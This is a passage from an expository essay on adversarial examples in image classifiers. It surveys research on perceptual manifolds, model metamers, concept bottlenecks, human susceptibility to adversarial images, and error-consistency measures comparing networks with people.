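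The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman by arguing that some features strike people as natural because noticing them helped their ancestors survive, which gives people some reason to trust those features. Buckner's central point, developed further in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, is that this does not count against other features. Evolution may have left people unable to see patterns that are just as reliable. Quine himself expected mature sciences to replace intuitive similarity with whatever features produced the best-supported theories. Neural networks might find some of these features because they were not shaped by the same evolutionary pressures.

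Eyesight gives a simpler example. Most people have three types of colour-detecting cell, but many animals have four. A patch of feathers that looks dull to a person may stand out to another bird and matter in its choice of a mate. The extra colours are real patterns in the feathers, even though most people can't see them. Buckner also speculates that AlphaFold's early success at predicting the shapes of proteins may have depended on patterns that span the whole molecule and that people cannot grasp.

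However, a pattern can be useful for prediction without being part of the thing itself. Buckner calls such patterns artefacts. They arise from how an instrument interacts with the world, as lens flare does in a photograph. Similarly, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn has not changed. Someone who knows about the Doppler effect can use the drop to work out the train's speed, while someone who doesn't will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

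Buckner proposes distinguishing artefacts from real patterns by studying the same question with several different methods, an approach borrowed from sociology. A pattern that appears in many different kinds of network is less likely to be an artefact of one design.

He also wants researchers to classify fragile features by type, building on two types that Goh described. Some are collections of weak signals that are useful only in combination, and these may be worth keeping. Others mix a sound feature with a useless one, as grue mixes green with blue. For example, a detector might respond to whiskers plus an irrelevant speckle. Removing the speckle would not reduce the detector's accuracy and would leave an attacker with less to change.

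### Whether using them is a mistake

A classifier that labels a dog a cat because of an added texture is arguably making a mistake, because people who ask it for cats want to know whether there is a cat in the picture. The texture is poor evidence of a cat whenever someone has a motive to add it to a dog, which they can do without otherwise changing the dog's appearance. The user also has no way to notice when the classifier is wrong. Buckner warns against relying on such patterns before anyone understands where they come from.

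On the other hand, the texture may be good evidence by any ordinary standard. If it occurs mostly in pictures of cats, using it makes the network more accurate on unaltered pictures. When an attacker forges the texture, the network is like a bank clerk who accepts a perfect forgery and so reaches a false conclusion without reasoning badly.

Putnam's and Kripke's arguments also imply that fur and whiskers, like the texture, are only signs that something is a cat. This weakens the case for preferring visible features on the grounds that they are part of what makes something a cat. But people can see fur and whiskers, and these are harder to fake than the texture with a small change to the pixels, which are good reasons to prefer them in a security camera. Those reasons matter less to a biologist who wants the most accurate count of cats in photographs that nobody has tampered with.

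Buckner similarly thinks the answer depends on the task. Adding smooth waves together to approximate a sudden jump always produces an overshoot near the jump. In a recording of a heartbeat, the overshoot could help show when the heart contracts, so it would be sensible to use it for measuring the heart rate. It would be dangerous to use it for setting a pacemaker, because it would give a false reading of the voltage.

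It can also be unclear what a network's features represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a unit, and for what it stands for, such as whiskers. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. If a unit named "whiskers" responds to a texture in a picture of a dog, it may be misrepresenting the dog as having that kind of whiskers, or it may be correctly representing the texture and have a misleading name. The right description depends on what gives a network's internal states their content, and philosophers don't agree on this even for human minds.

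The strong claim is false whether or not the network was reasonable to call the altered dog a cat, because people can't see the texture and would not call the dog a cat. The claim would still be false even if every such error came from using real evidence sensibly.

The claim would change if people could learn the concepts that networks use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. But they conjecture that people can understand the methods by which networks succeed on new data, a view they call explanatory optimism. They argue that the attempt to explain networks through their inner workings can succeed only if this conjecture is true.

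People can understand a pattern without being able to see it, as with ultraviolet markings on flowers. But Buckner mentions that special training or augmented-reality headsets might let people grasp the patterns directly. Someone wearing such a headset might also be fooled by the altered dog. That would make the strong claim easier to satisfy without any improvement in the classifier, so a fair test has to compare the classifier with people using their ordinary eyesight.

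## Which images a network accepts as a cat

The strong claim covers every image a classifier could receive, but tests of robust accuracy use only images very close to some photograph. Salvatore and colleagues searched much more widely, studying the set of all images to which a network gives a particular class, such as cat, a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. The human counterpart would be every image that a person would confidently call a cat.

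### Climbing from noise

To find members of a network's "cat" set, they used a procedure like projected gradient descent, but without a budget. They filled an image with noise, drawing each pixel value at random between 0 and 1, and then changed the pixels step by step to raise the cat probability until it exceeded 0.9. For most networks, the results still look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues then estimated how many directions these images vary in, using the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the images' main perpendicular directions, the ratio is

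(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the variances, divided by the sum of their squares. For images with only three pixel values and variances of 1, 1 and 1, it is 9/3 = 3. With variances of 10, 1 and 1, it is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one line.

Each CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. For an ordinary network with 95% accuracy on unaltered pictures and no robust accuracy, the "cat" set had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of cats. For ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 values, the ratio was over 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs.

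CLIP, which matches pictures with text, gives a similarity score instead of a class probability, so Salvatore and colleagues collected images that scored at least 0.6 with a given text. For scenes such as "a photo of a bedroom", the ratio was over 135,000, and it was just as high for a string of gibberish. They tested "a photo of a cat" only on small images, where the ratio was 2,650. The threshold of 0.6 is strange because it leaves typical photographs of cats out of CLIP's "cat" set. Ordinary photographs typically score only about 0.3 with a simple description such as "an image of a cat".

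### What the 3,060 dimensions measure

The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) that small samples bias the participation ratio. For pure noise, N samples with D values each give a ratio of about D/(1 + D/N). A million noise images of this size would therefore have a ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as that of the network's "cat" images. A million noise images of ImageNet size would have a ratio of about 131,000.

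A slight change to noise is enough for an ordinary network to classify it confidently as a cat, so the finished images keep nearly all the variation they started with. A critic who repeated the sampling from single-colour images, which vary only in their amounts of red, green and blue, got a ratio of about 3. In both cases, the ratio reflects the starting images more than the set of images the network accepts as cats.

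The sampling shows that a small change to almost any noise image makes an ordinary network confidently classify it as a cat. This is a serious mismatch with how people classify images, regardless of the dimension of the set of images the network accepts as cats.

### The ellipsoid argument

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a high-dimensional set would lie close to every image. They replace the set with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that extends in d of the D directions and is centred on a random point. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

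(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds that amount. In the other directions, only the distance beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts.

For small images and d = 10, the squared distance is about 510, almost as much as the 512 between two random images. In simulations with d = 3,072, it fell to about 50.

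Those simulations used ellipsoids with radii from 6 to 30, chosen to match the estimated volume of an ordinary network's set. A set has to be large as well as high-dimensional to lie close to a random image. A ball of radius 0.1 also has 3,072 dimensions, but the same formula puts its squared distance from a random image at about 507. Even a squared distance of 50 is too far for the usual attacker, since changing every value by 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of only 3. Real networks are worse than the model suggests. For the least robust ones, the measured squared distance from noise to the set was close to zero.

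A set can also come close to every point in a space while filling very little of it. Strips 0.001 wide, spaced 0.1 apart, cover only 1% of a line, but every point on the line is within about 0.05 of a strip. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that adversarial images must occupy a very small volume, because otherwise random noise would often fool a network. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept "exponentially many" images that people would not, but they infer this from dimension rather than from measuring the volume.

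### Eighteen networks compared

If large, high-dimensional sets cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70%. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250. One network with 71% robust accuracy had ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and its samples for those classes looked like the animals. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, and its samples were unrecognisable.

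Robustness may cause the low ratio, rather than the other way around. A network that resists small changes to photographs probably resists small changes to noise too, so the climb has to alter the noise much more. If the climb adds similar shapes to every image, the images will vary in fewer directions, which would lower the ratio. The threshold also affects robust networks differently. They typically give the correct class of a photograph a probability of only 60% to 70%, so their sets above 0.9 must leave out many ordinary photographs.

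An earlier study by two of the same researchers and others, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found a different pattern. The team searched random flat slices through the space of images for an image that the network would assign to a chosen class. In three dimensions, a line usually meets a plane, because 1 + 2 = 3. Similarly, CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so if 50-dimensional slices are just large enough to meet the set of images assigned to the class, that set has about 3,072 − 50 = 3,022 dimensions. By this measure, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had sets with more than 3,000 dimensions, and the networks that coped better with random noise and other corruptions had higher-dimensional sets. These networks had no adversarial training, so both studies' results can be true, but the earlier result shows that a lower dimension doesn't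 always go with greater robustness.

### What people would accept

The figure of 10 dimensions for cats comes from photographs, which are only a small part of what people would accept as a cat. People would also accept a cat photograph with faint noise added. Since the noise can change every pixel value independently, the set of images people accept has, in the strict sense, all 3,072 dimensions, as the network's set does.

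Faint noise barely changes the participation ratio, but strong noise around a cat changes it a lot. Suppose the cat fills the middle quarter of a small picture and random noise fills the rest. If the cat part has a total variance of 48, spread evenly over ten directions, and the 2,304 noise values have a variance of 1/12 each, the ratio is

(48 + 192)² / (230 + 16) ≈ 234.

People could still see the cat, at least in a larger picture with the same layout. The critic who tried single-colour images also added noise to pictures in ways that people would tolerate, and got an average of about 250 for the most robust networks.

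Estimates of dimension vary widely even for photographs. Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of about 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, 26 times the later figure, and the reason for the difference is unclear. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) used other measures of dimension and got between 18 and 33 for CIFAR-10 cats. It also notes that estimators based on diffusion models, a kind of image generator, give much larger values for pictures.

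A fair comparison would start from noise and adjust the image step by step towards what people call a cat, but nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks as a guide instead, and found fairly small changes that shifted people's choice of category even when the starting image was noise. The images people accept as a cat may therefore also come closer to arbitrary images than the photographs suggest.

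### Images that a network treats as the same

Another way to compare networks with people is to find images that a network treats as equivalent and ask people what they see. Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if they look the same to people, as two mixtures of coloured light can. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activity at one layer for a natural picture, then altered a noise image until it produced nearly the same activity. Every later layer then also responded nearly the same way, and the network gave both images the same label.

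People sorted these model metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard image networks in the main tests, people easily recognised metamers made from early layers but did little better than chance on those from the last layers. The pattern was the same for sounds made from speech-recognition networks.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural pictures. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image network. The two were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers.

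These results make sense because the two tests detect different errors. Attacks find images that people would accept as a cat but the network does not, while metamers can be images that the network accepts as a cat but people do not. The strong claim is that the network makes neither error, so high robust accuracy alone can't establish it.

Like the search for perceptual manifolds, the search for metamers may find some kinds of image more easily than others. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images that differ as much as possible from an original but that a network still treats as similar to it. For the last layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers. The unrecognisable metamers still exist, but a different search can make the same network look much better.

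### What a concept bottleneck would change

Suppose a model accepts an image as a cat only if its scores for fur, whiskers and pointed ears all exceed 0.9. A cat photograph scores 0.95 on each, and no score changes by more than 2 per unit of distance between images. Every image less than 0.025 from the photograph then passes all three tests, so the accepted images include a small ball around the photograph that extends in all 3,072 dimensions of pixel space.

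The same reasoning works for any finite number of concepts. If each detector's score changes continuously with the pixels, the images that score above its threshold form an open region, meaning that any small enough change to an image's pixels keeps it in the region. The overlap of several open regions is also open. Adding a concept can therefore shrink the set of accepted images or empty it, but can't otherwise reduce its strict dimension.

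A set can become much smaller without getting much further from a photograph of a dog. If each of ten concepts halves the set, only 1/1,024 of its volume remains. But a set with 3,072 dimensions shrinks to that fraction of its volume if it contracts by 0.23% in every direction. The attacker's task depends on the distance from the dog to the overlap, which is at least as large as the distance to the hardest single concept but may not be much larger. In the toy model of detectors with independent weights, the distance to the overlap grew only with the square root of the number of detectors.

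Adding a concept bottleneck may not even shrink the set of images a network accepts as a cat. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) added concept layers to trained networks and found that meaningless concepts, made from random weighted sums of the network's internal features, could give competitive accuracy. If the features vary in only 50 dimensions, for example, 50 such sums are generally enough to work out all of them. The class head can then reconstruct the original features and accept exactly the same images as before. The proof that this is possible assumes that the features lie in a flat subspace.

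The concept regions may also have little to do with the named concepts for images unlike clean photographs. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tested three models on severely corrupted ImageNet pictures, and the highest-ranked concept changed in 82% to 91% of the pictures. Nearly all possible images are much further from a clean photograph than these were.

No published study appears to have measured the accepted set, or made metamers, for a concept bottleneck model. The closest evidence comes from combining whole networks. Fort and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks lowered the accepted set's effective dimension. For small groups, the shortfall from the full 3,072 dimensions grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, so if one network's set fell 20 dimensions short, the set for three would fall about 60 short. This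 is consistent with the overlap argument, because their measure depends on how far a set extends as well as on its strict dimension.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also combined networks, adjusting each image to match several at once by switching between them every few steps. The resulting metamers could look natural and recognisable, unlike those made from the late layers of a single network. Feather and colleagues had found that networks mostly fail to recognise one another's metamers, so requiring an image to match several networks removes many that only one would accept. Concept detectors that share most of their layers probably make many of the same mistakes, so combining them would remove fewer of these images.

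## Whether people are fooled by the same images

To test the strong claim that interpretable classifiers fail only where a human could also fail, researchers must test people as well as classifiers. The word "could" doesn't specify who is looking, for how long, or which answers they may give.

### How easily a person could fail

The weakest reading requires only that at least one person gets the picture wrong. People sometimes misread labels or press the wrong button. If each person makes such a mistake on a random 1% of pictures, the chance that at least one of 500 people gets a given picture wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. The strong claim is then true of nearly any classifier, including one that labels a sharp photograph of a dog "cat".

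Forcing people to choose between two labels can make the claim just as easy to satisfy. Someone shown an aeroplane who can answer only "cat" or "dog" has to be wrong. If one of the labels is right, the claim is harder to satisfy, but people will still be wrong about half the time on pictures they can't make sense of.

A time limit makes the claim more demanding. People who see pictures for only a fraction of a second mislabel some but not all of them, so a classifier could contradict the claim by mislabelling a picture that people recognise at a glance.

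Under the most demanding reading, a picture fools people only if most of them get it wrong even when they can look for as long as they like and answer "neither". A picture of a lifelike robot cat meets this standard, but a dog photo with slightly altered pixels normally doesn't. The standard is even stricter if people must make the same mistake as the classifier.

### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

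In the first careful test, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018) asked 38 people to sort photographs into one of two classes, such as cat or dog. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that limited further processing.

The researchers had altered some of the photographs so that ten networks would assign them to the other class of the pair. To make the attack more likely to work on people, they used a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a 0-to-255 scale, four times the common limit. People could see the changes, but given enough time they would generally still name the right class.

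Any visible noise might cause mistakes, so the researchers also flipped the same changes upside down before adding them to the photographs. The flipped changes altered the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the unflipped attacks succeeded on 57% to 89%.

People made modestly more mistakes with the attacked pictures than with the flipped controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of people, in which the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. People therefore resisted most of the attacks that fooled networks, even when they saw the pictures only briefly.

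In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to choose "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". For all three pairs of classes, they picked the class the image had been altered towards more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the picture hard to see. The bias was significant in people's quicker answers but not in their slowest ones.

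Veerabadran and colleagues also ran the cat and dog test without a time limit. People got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers suspect that such large changes sometimes hide the parts of the animal that people need to see.

### Guessing the machine's label

Some fooling images look like abstract patterns or television static. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled such pictures and asked them to guess the label. In the first of eight experiments, people saw 48 pictures and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

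In a later experiment, people answered "What is this?" by choosing from 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone report that 90% of participants chose the network's label more often than chance. The researchers concluded that people can often tell what a network is responding to, but doubted that people could do so when the changes are too faint to see.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that the 90% figure is misleading. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network about once on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. By that standard, about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the network. The average person matched it on 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half of the pictures.

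Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple clues such as colour. One picture, which a network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve, so "volcano" might seem the best choice among random alternatives. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Over ten pictures with four labels each, where guessing would give 25% agreement, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when the alternatives shared the obvious features.

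Another experiment used new static-like pictures that networks classified confidently. People matched these to the networks' labels no better than chance, and no single picture was matched significantly more often than chance. People did no better on pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks. When the alternatives were similar-looking, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance.

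These results show that forced choice is a poor test of the strong claim, because the experimenter can raise or lower agreement by changing the alternatives. They also show that people can choose a label without believing it. A person may pick "volcano" only because the other three answers fit even worse.

### Small changes and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, and let people look for as long as they wanted. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of a picture side by side. For example, one copy of an omelette picture might be altered so that networks would label it "cat", and the other altered towards "truck". People chose the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks and more like a truck in others.

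With changes of only 2, people chose the copy that the attack predicted in 52% of trials. The effect was reliable but small, at 0.18 times the standard deviation between people. A network not used to make the changes chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, describes trying the test on the audience. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the copy altered towards "cat", though people voting in public can influence each other.

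This shows that people are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks use, but not that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat. People who classified single attacked pictures made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16. So at the sizes of change that researchers normally use, ordinary networks make many errors that people with time to look do not.

### Changes made with robust networks

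The result is very different when the attacker uses an adversarially trained network to design the changes. Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs of animals and showed each one for 200 milliseconds to people who chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The changes had a Euclidean length of at most 30, which is about 20/255 per pixel value if spread evenly over a picture. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of length 30 barely affect what people see.

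Image changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the changes were designed with a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Mixing in part of a real photograph of that category, with the same limit on how much the image could change, had no such effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

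A robust network is hard to fool with faint patterns, so an attack has to change features that people can see. In the earlier example with fur and a faint texture, an attack on the robust rule changes the fur about 40 times as much as an attack of the same length on the ordinary rule.

Veerabadran and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in networks without adversarial training. They compared image changes made using convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring areas, with changes made using networks that can directly relate distant parts of a picture. People more often chose images altered using the second kind of network as looking like the attacker's class. These networks relied more on shape, and the changes made with them followed edges more closely.

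Studies using other methods also find that robust networks are closer to people. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, people were better at classifying images that a robust network treats as equivalent than images that a standard network treats as equivalent. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used brain scans to compare models of the areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Only the models built on robust networks responded to small changes in brain-like ways.

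### What this means for a human-like classifier

Faint textures would not fool a classifier that used exactly the features people use, but changes like those of Gaziv and colleagues would. By the measure used for classifiers, people have a robust accuracy of at most about 10% against changes of length 30. The true figure could be lower, because the researchers had to design the attack on a network instead of a human brain. A human-like classifier could therefore satisfy the strong claim and still do badly on a robustness test that allows large changes.

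Some of those failures might not be mistakes, since a change that alters what most people see may also make the original label wrong. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their changes small enough that people with unlimited time would still give the original label. They note that an experiment meant to fool people who have no time limit would need another way to establish the right answer.

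The problem may already affect tests at the usual attack limit of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks on a classifier that combines several resolutions of each picture. The attacks that fooled it within this limit quite often changed what people saw in a similar way. Robustness tests count every such case as a failure, so they may understate how well a classifier matches human judgement.

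### Where robust networks and people disagree

Gaziv and colleagues found that shifting people's answers as much as a robust network's still took about twice as large a change to the image. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences directly. They took four of the most robust networks for ImageNet photographs and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture "lion" and another "race car". They made the pictures with an image generator, so the pictures contained object-like shapes instead of static.

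Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit. Ten people judged each of the 1,008 pictures. A person's answer matched the majority view of the other nine about 86% of the time, but matched each network's label only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

The average over all four networks was bound to be about 50%, because the two networks being compared always gave opposite answers and a person had to agree with exactly one of them. The networks' scores are therefore not as bad as they sound. No network did better than the others, which is more informative, because a network that closely matched human judgement could have scored about 86% while its rivals scored less.

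A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people significantly more often than the less robust ones.

The pictures are also counterexamples to the strong claim, at least for robust opaque networks. Whenever all ten people chose the same label, one of the two networks had confidently given a label that none of them chose. Adversarial training directly trains a network to keep its answers stable only near its training photographs, which is probably why robust networks can share many of people's sensitivities and still label these pictures differently.

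None of these experiments tested a concept bottleneck model. A bottleneck might bring a network's judgements closer to people's, but only if its concept detectors were accurate on unfamiliar pictures as well as ordinary photographs.

### Measuring shared errors

Researchers can give people and networks the same difficult pictures, rather than pictures designed to fool a network, and compare which ones they get wrong. Two accurate observers will agree on most pictures by chance, so the comparison has to allow for that. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which applies the statistic Cohen's kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong.

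If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is the share actually observed, then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two observers are each 80% accurate. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, a total of 68%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 76%, then κ = (0.76 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.25. Out of 100 pictures, each observer misses 20, and they both miss 8 of the same ones instead of the 4 expected by chance. A κ of 1 would mean that they miss exactly the same pictures.

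Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used κ to measure how much two observers' errors fell on the same pictures, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. The average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. Networks were far more consistent with one another, with a κ of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain.

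More recent models are closer to people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give these figures for a standard collection of distorted pictures, which people saw for 200 milliseconds:

| Observer | Average κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large network | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
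| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP with a filter fitted to human errors | 0.38 | 73% |

Blurring the pictures closed more than half of the gap between OpenCLIP and people, without retraining the network. Wolff and colleagues explain that the eye and the early visual system lose fine detail during a brief glimpse, so blurring gives the network roughly the information that people had. This improvement is less impressive because they fitted the blur filter to the same pictures they tested it on.

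Studies with other tasks also find partial agreement. *LAION-C* (2025) reports a κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models on new kinds of distortion. In *HumanVQA* (2026), agreement with the majority of people was about 0.4 for the best of 20 models that answer questions about pictures. Agreement between a single person and the other people was 0.51 and 0.63 in the two conditions without brief viewing, but only 0.37 and 0.39 in those with brief viewing.

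Greater accuracy does not always make a model more humanlike. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how models group the elements of a picture. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, was more accurate than people, but its errors matched the human pattern less closely than those of Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement between pairs of people also varied widely, from κ = 0.15 to 0.81.

### What kappa leaves out

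*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) points out that a low κ can partly reflect a difference in accuracy. In the extreme case, a classifier that is always right has a κ of zero with any person who makes mistakes, yet it satisfies the strong claim because it never fails.

The strong claim requires only that the classifier's errors fall among the pictures that people could get wrong. Suppose a person misses 20 of 100 pictures and a classifier misses only 5, all of them among those 20. The classifier makes no error that the person avoids, but κ is only 0.35. Another classifier could have the same κ and make some errors that no person would make.

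Kappa also doesn't depend on which wrong label each observer gives. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) defines two observers as jointly incorrect whenever both give a wrong label. If a person mistakes a blurred dog for a wolf and a classifier labels it "truck", the two errors count as consistent.

A direct test of the strong claim would show people the pictures that a classifier gets wrong, and give them plenty of time and the option to answer "none of these". Khan and colleagues' digit classifier still needs such a test.

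### The cost of failing like a person

A classifier that failed exactly where people do would satisfy the strong claim, but any robot, disguise or illusion that misled people would also mislead it. An attacker could also use a robust network to make images that fool it, as Gaziv and colleagues did with people.

People would also find it harder to catch the errors of a classifier that fails on the same images they do. Suppose a classifier with 80% accuracy labels 100 pictures, and a person with the same accuracy then labels them independently to check its work. If their errors are unrelated, the person can correct 16 of the classifier's 20 mistakes. At a κ of 0.25, the person can correct 12. If both fail on exactly the same pictures, the person can correct none.
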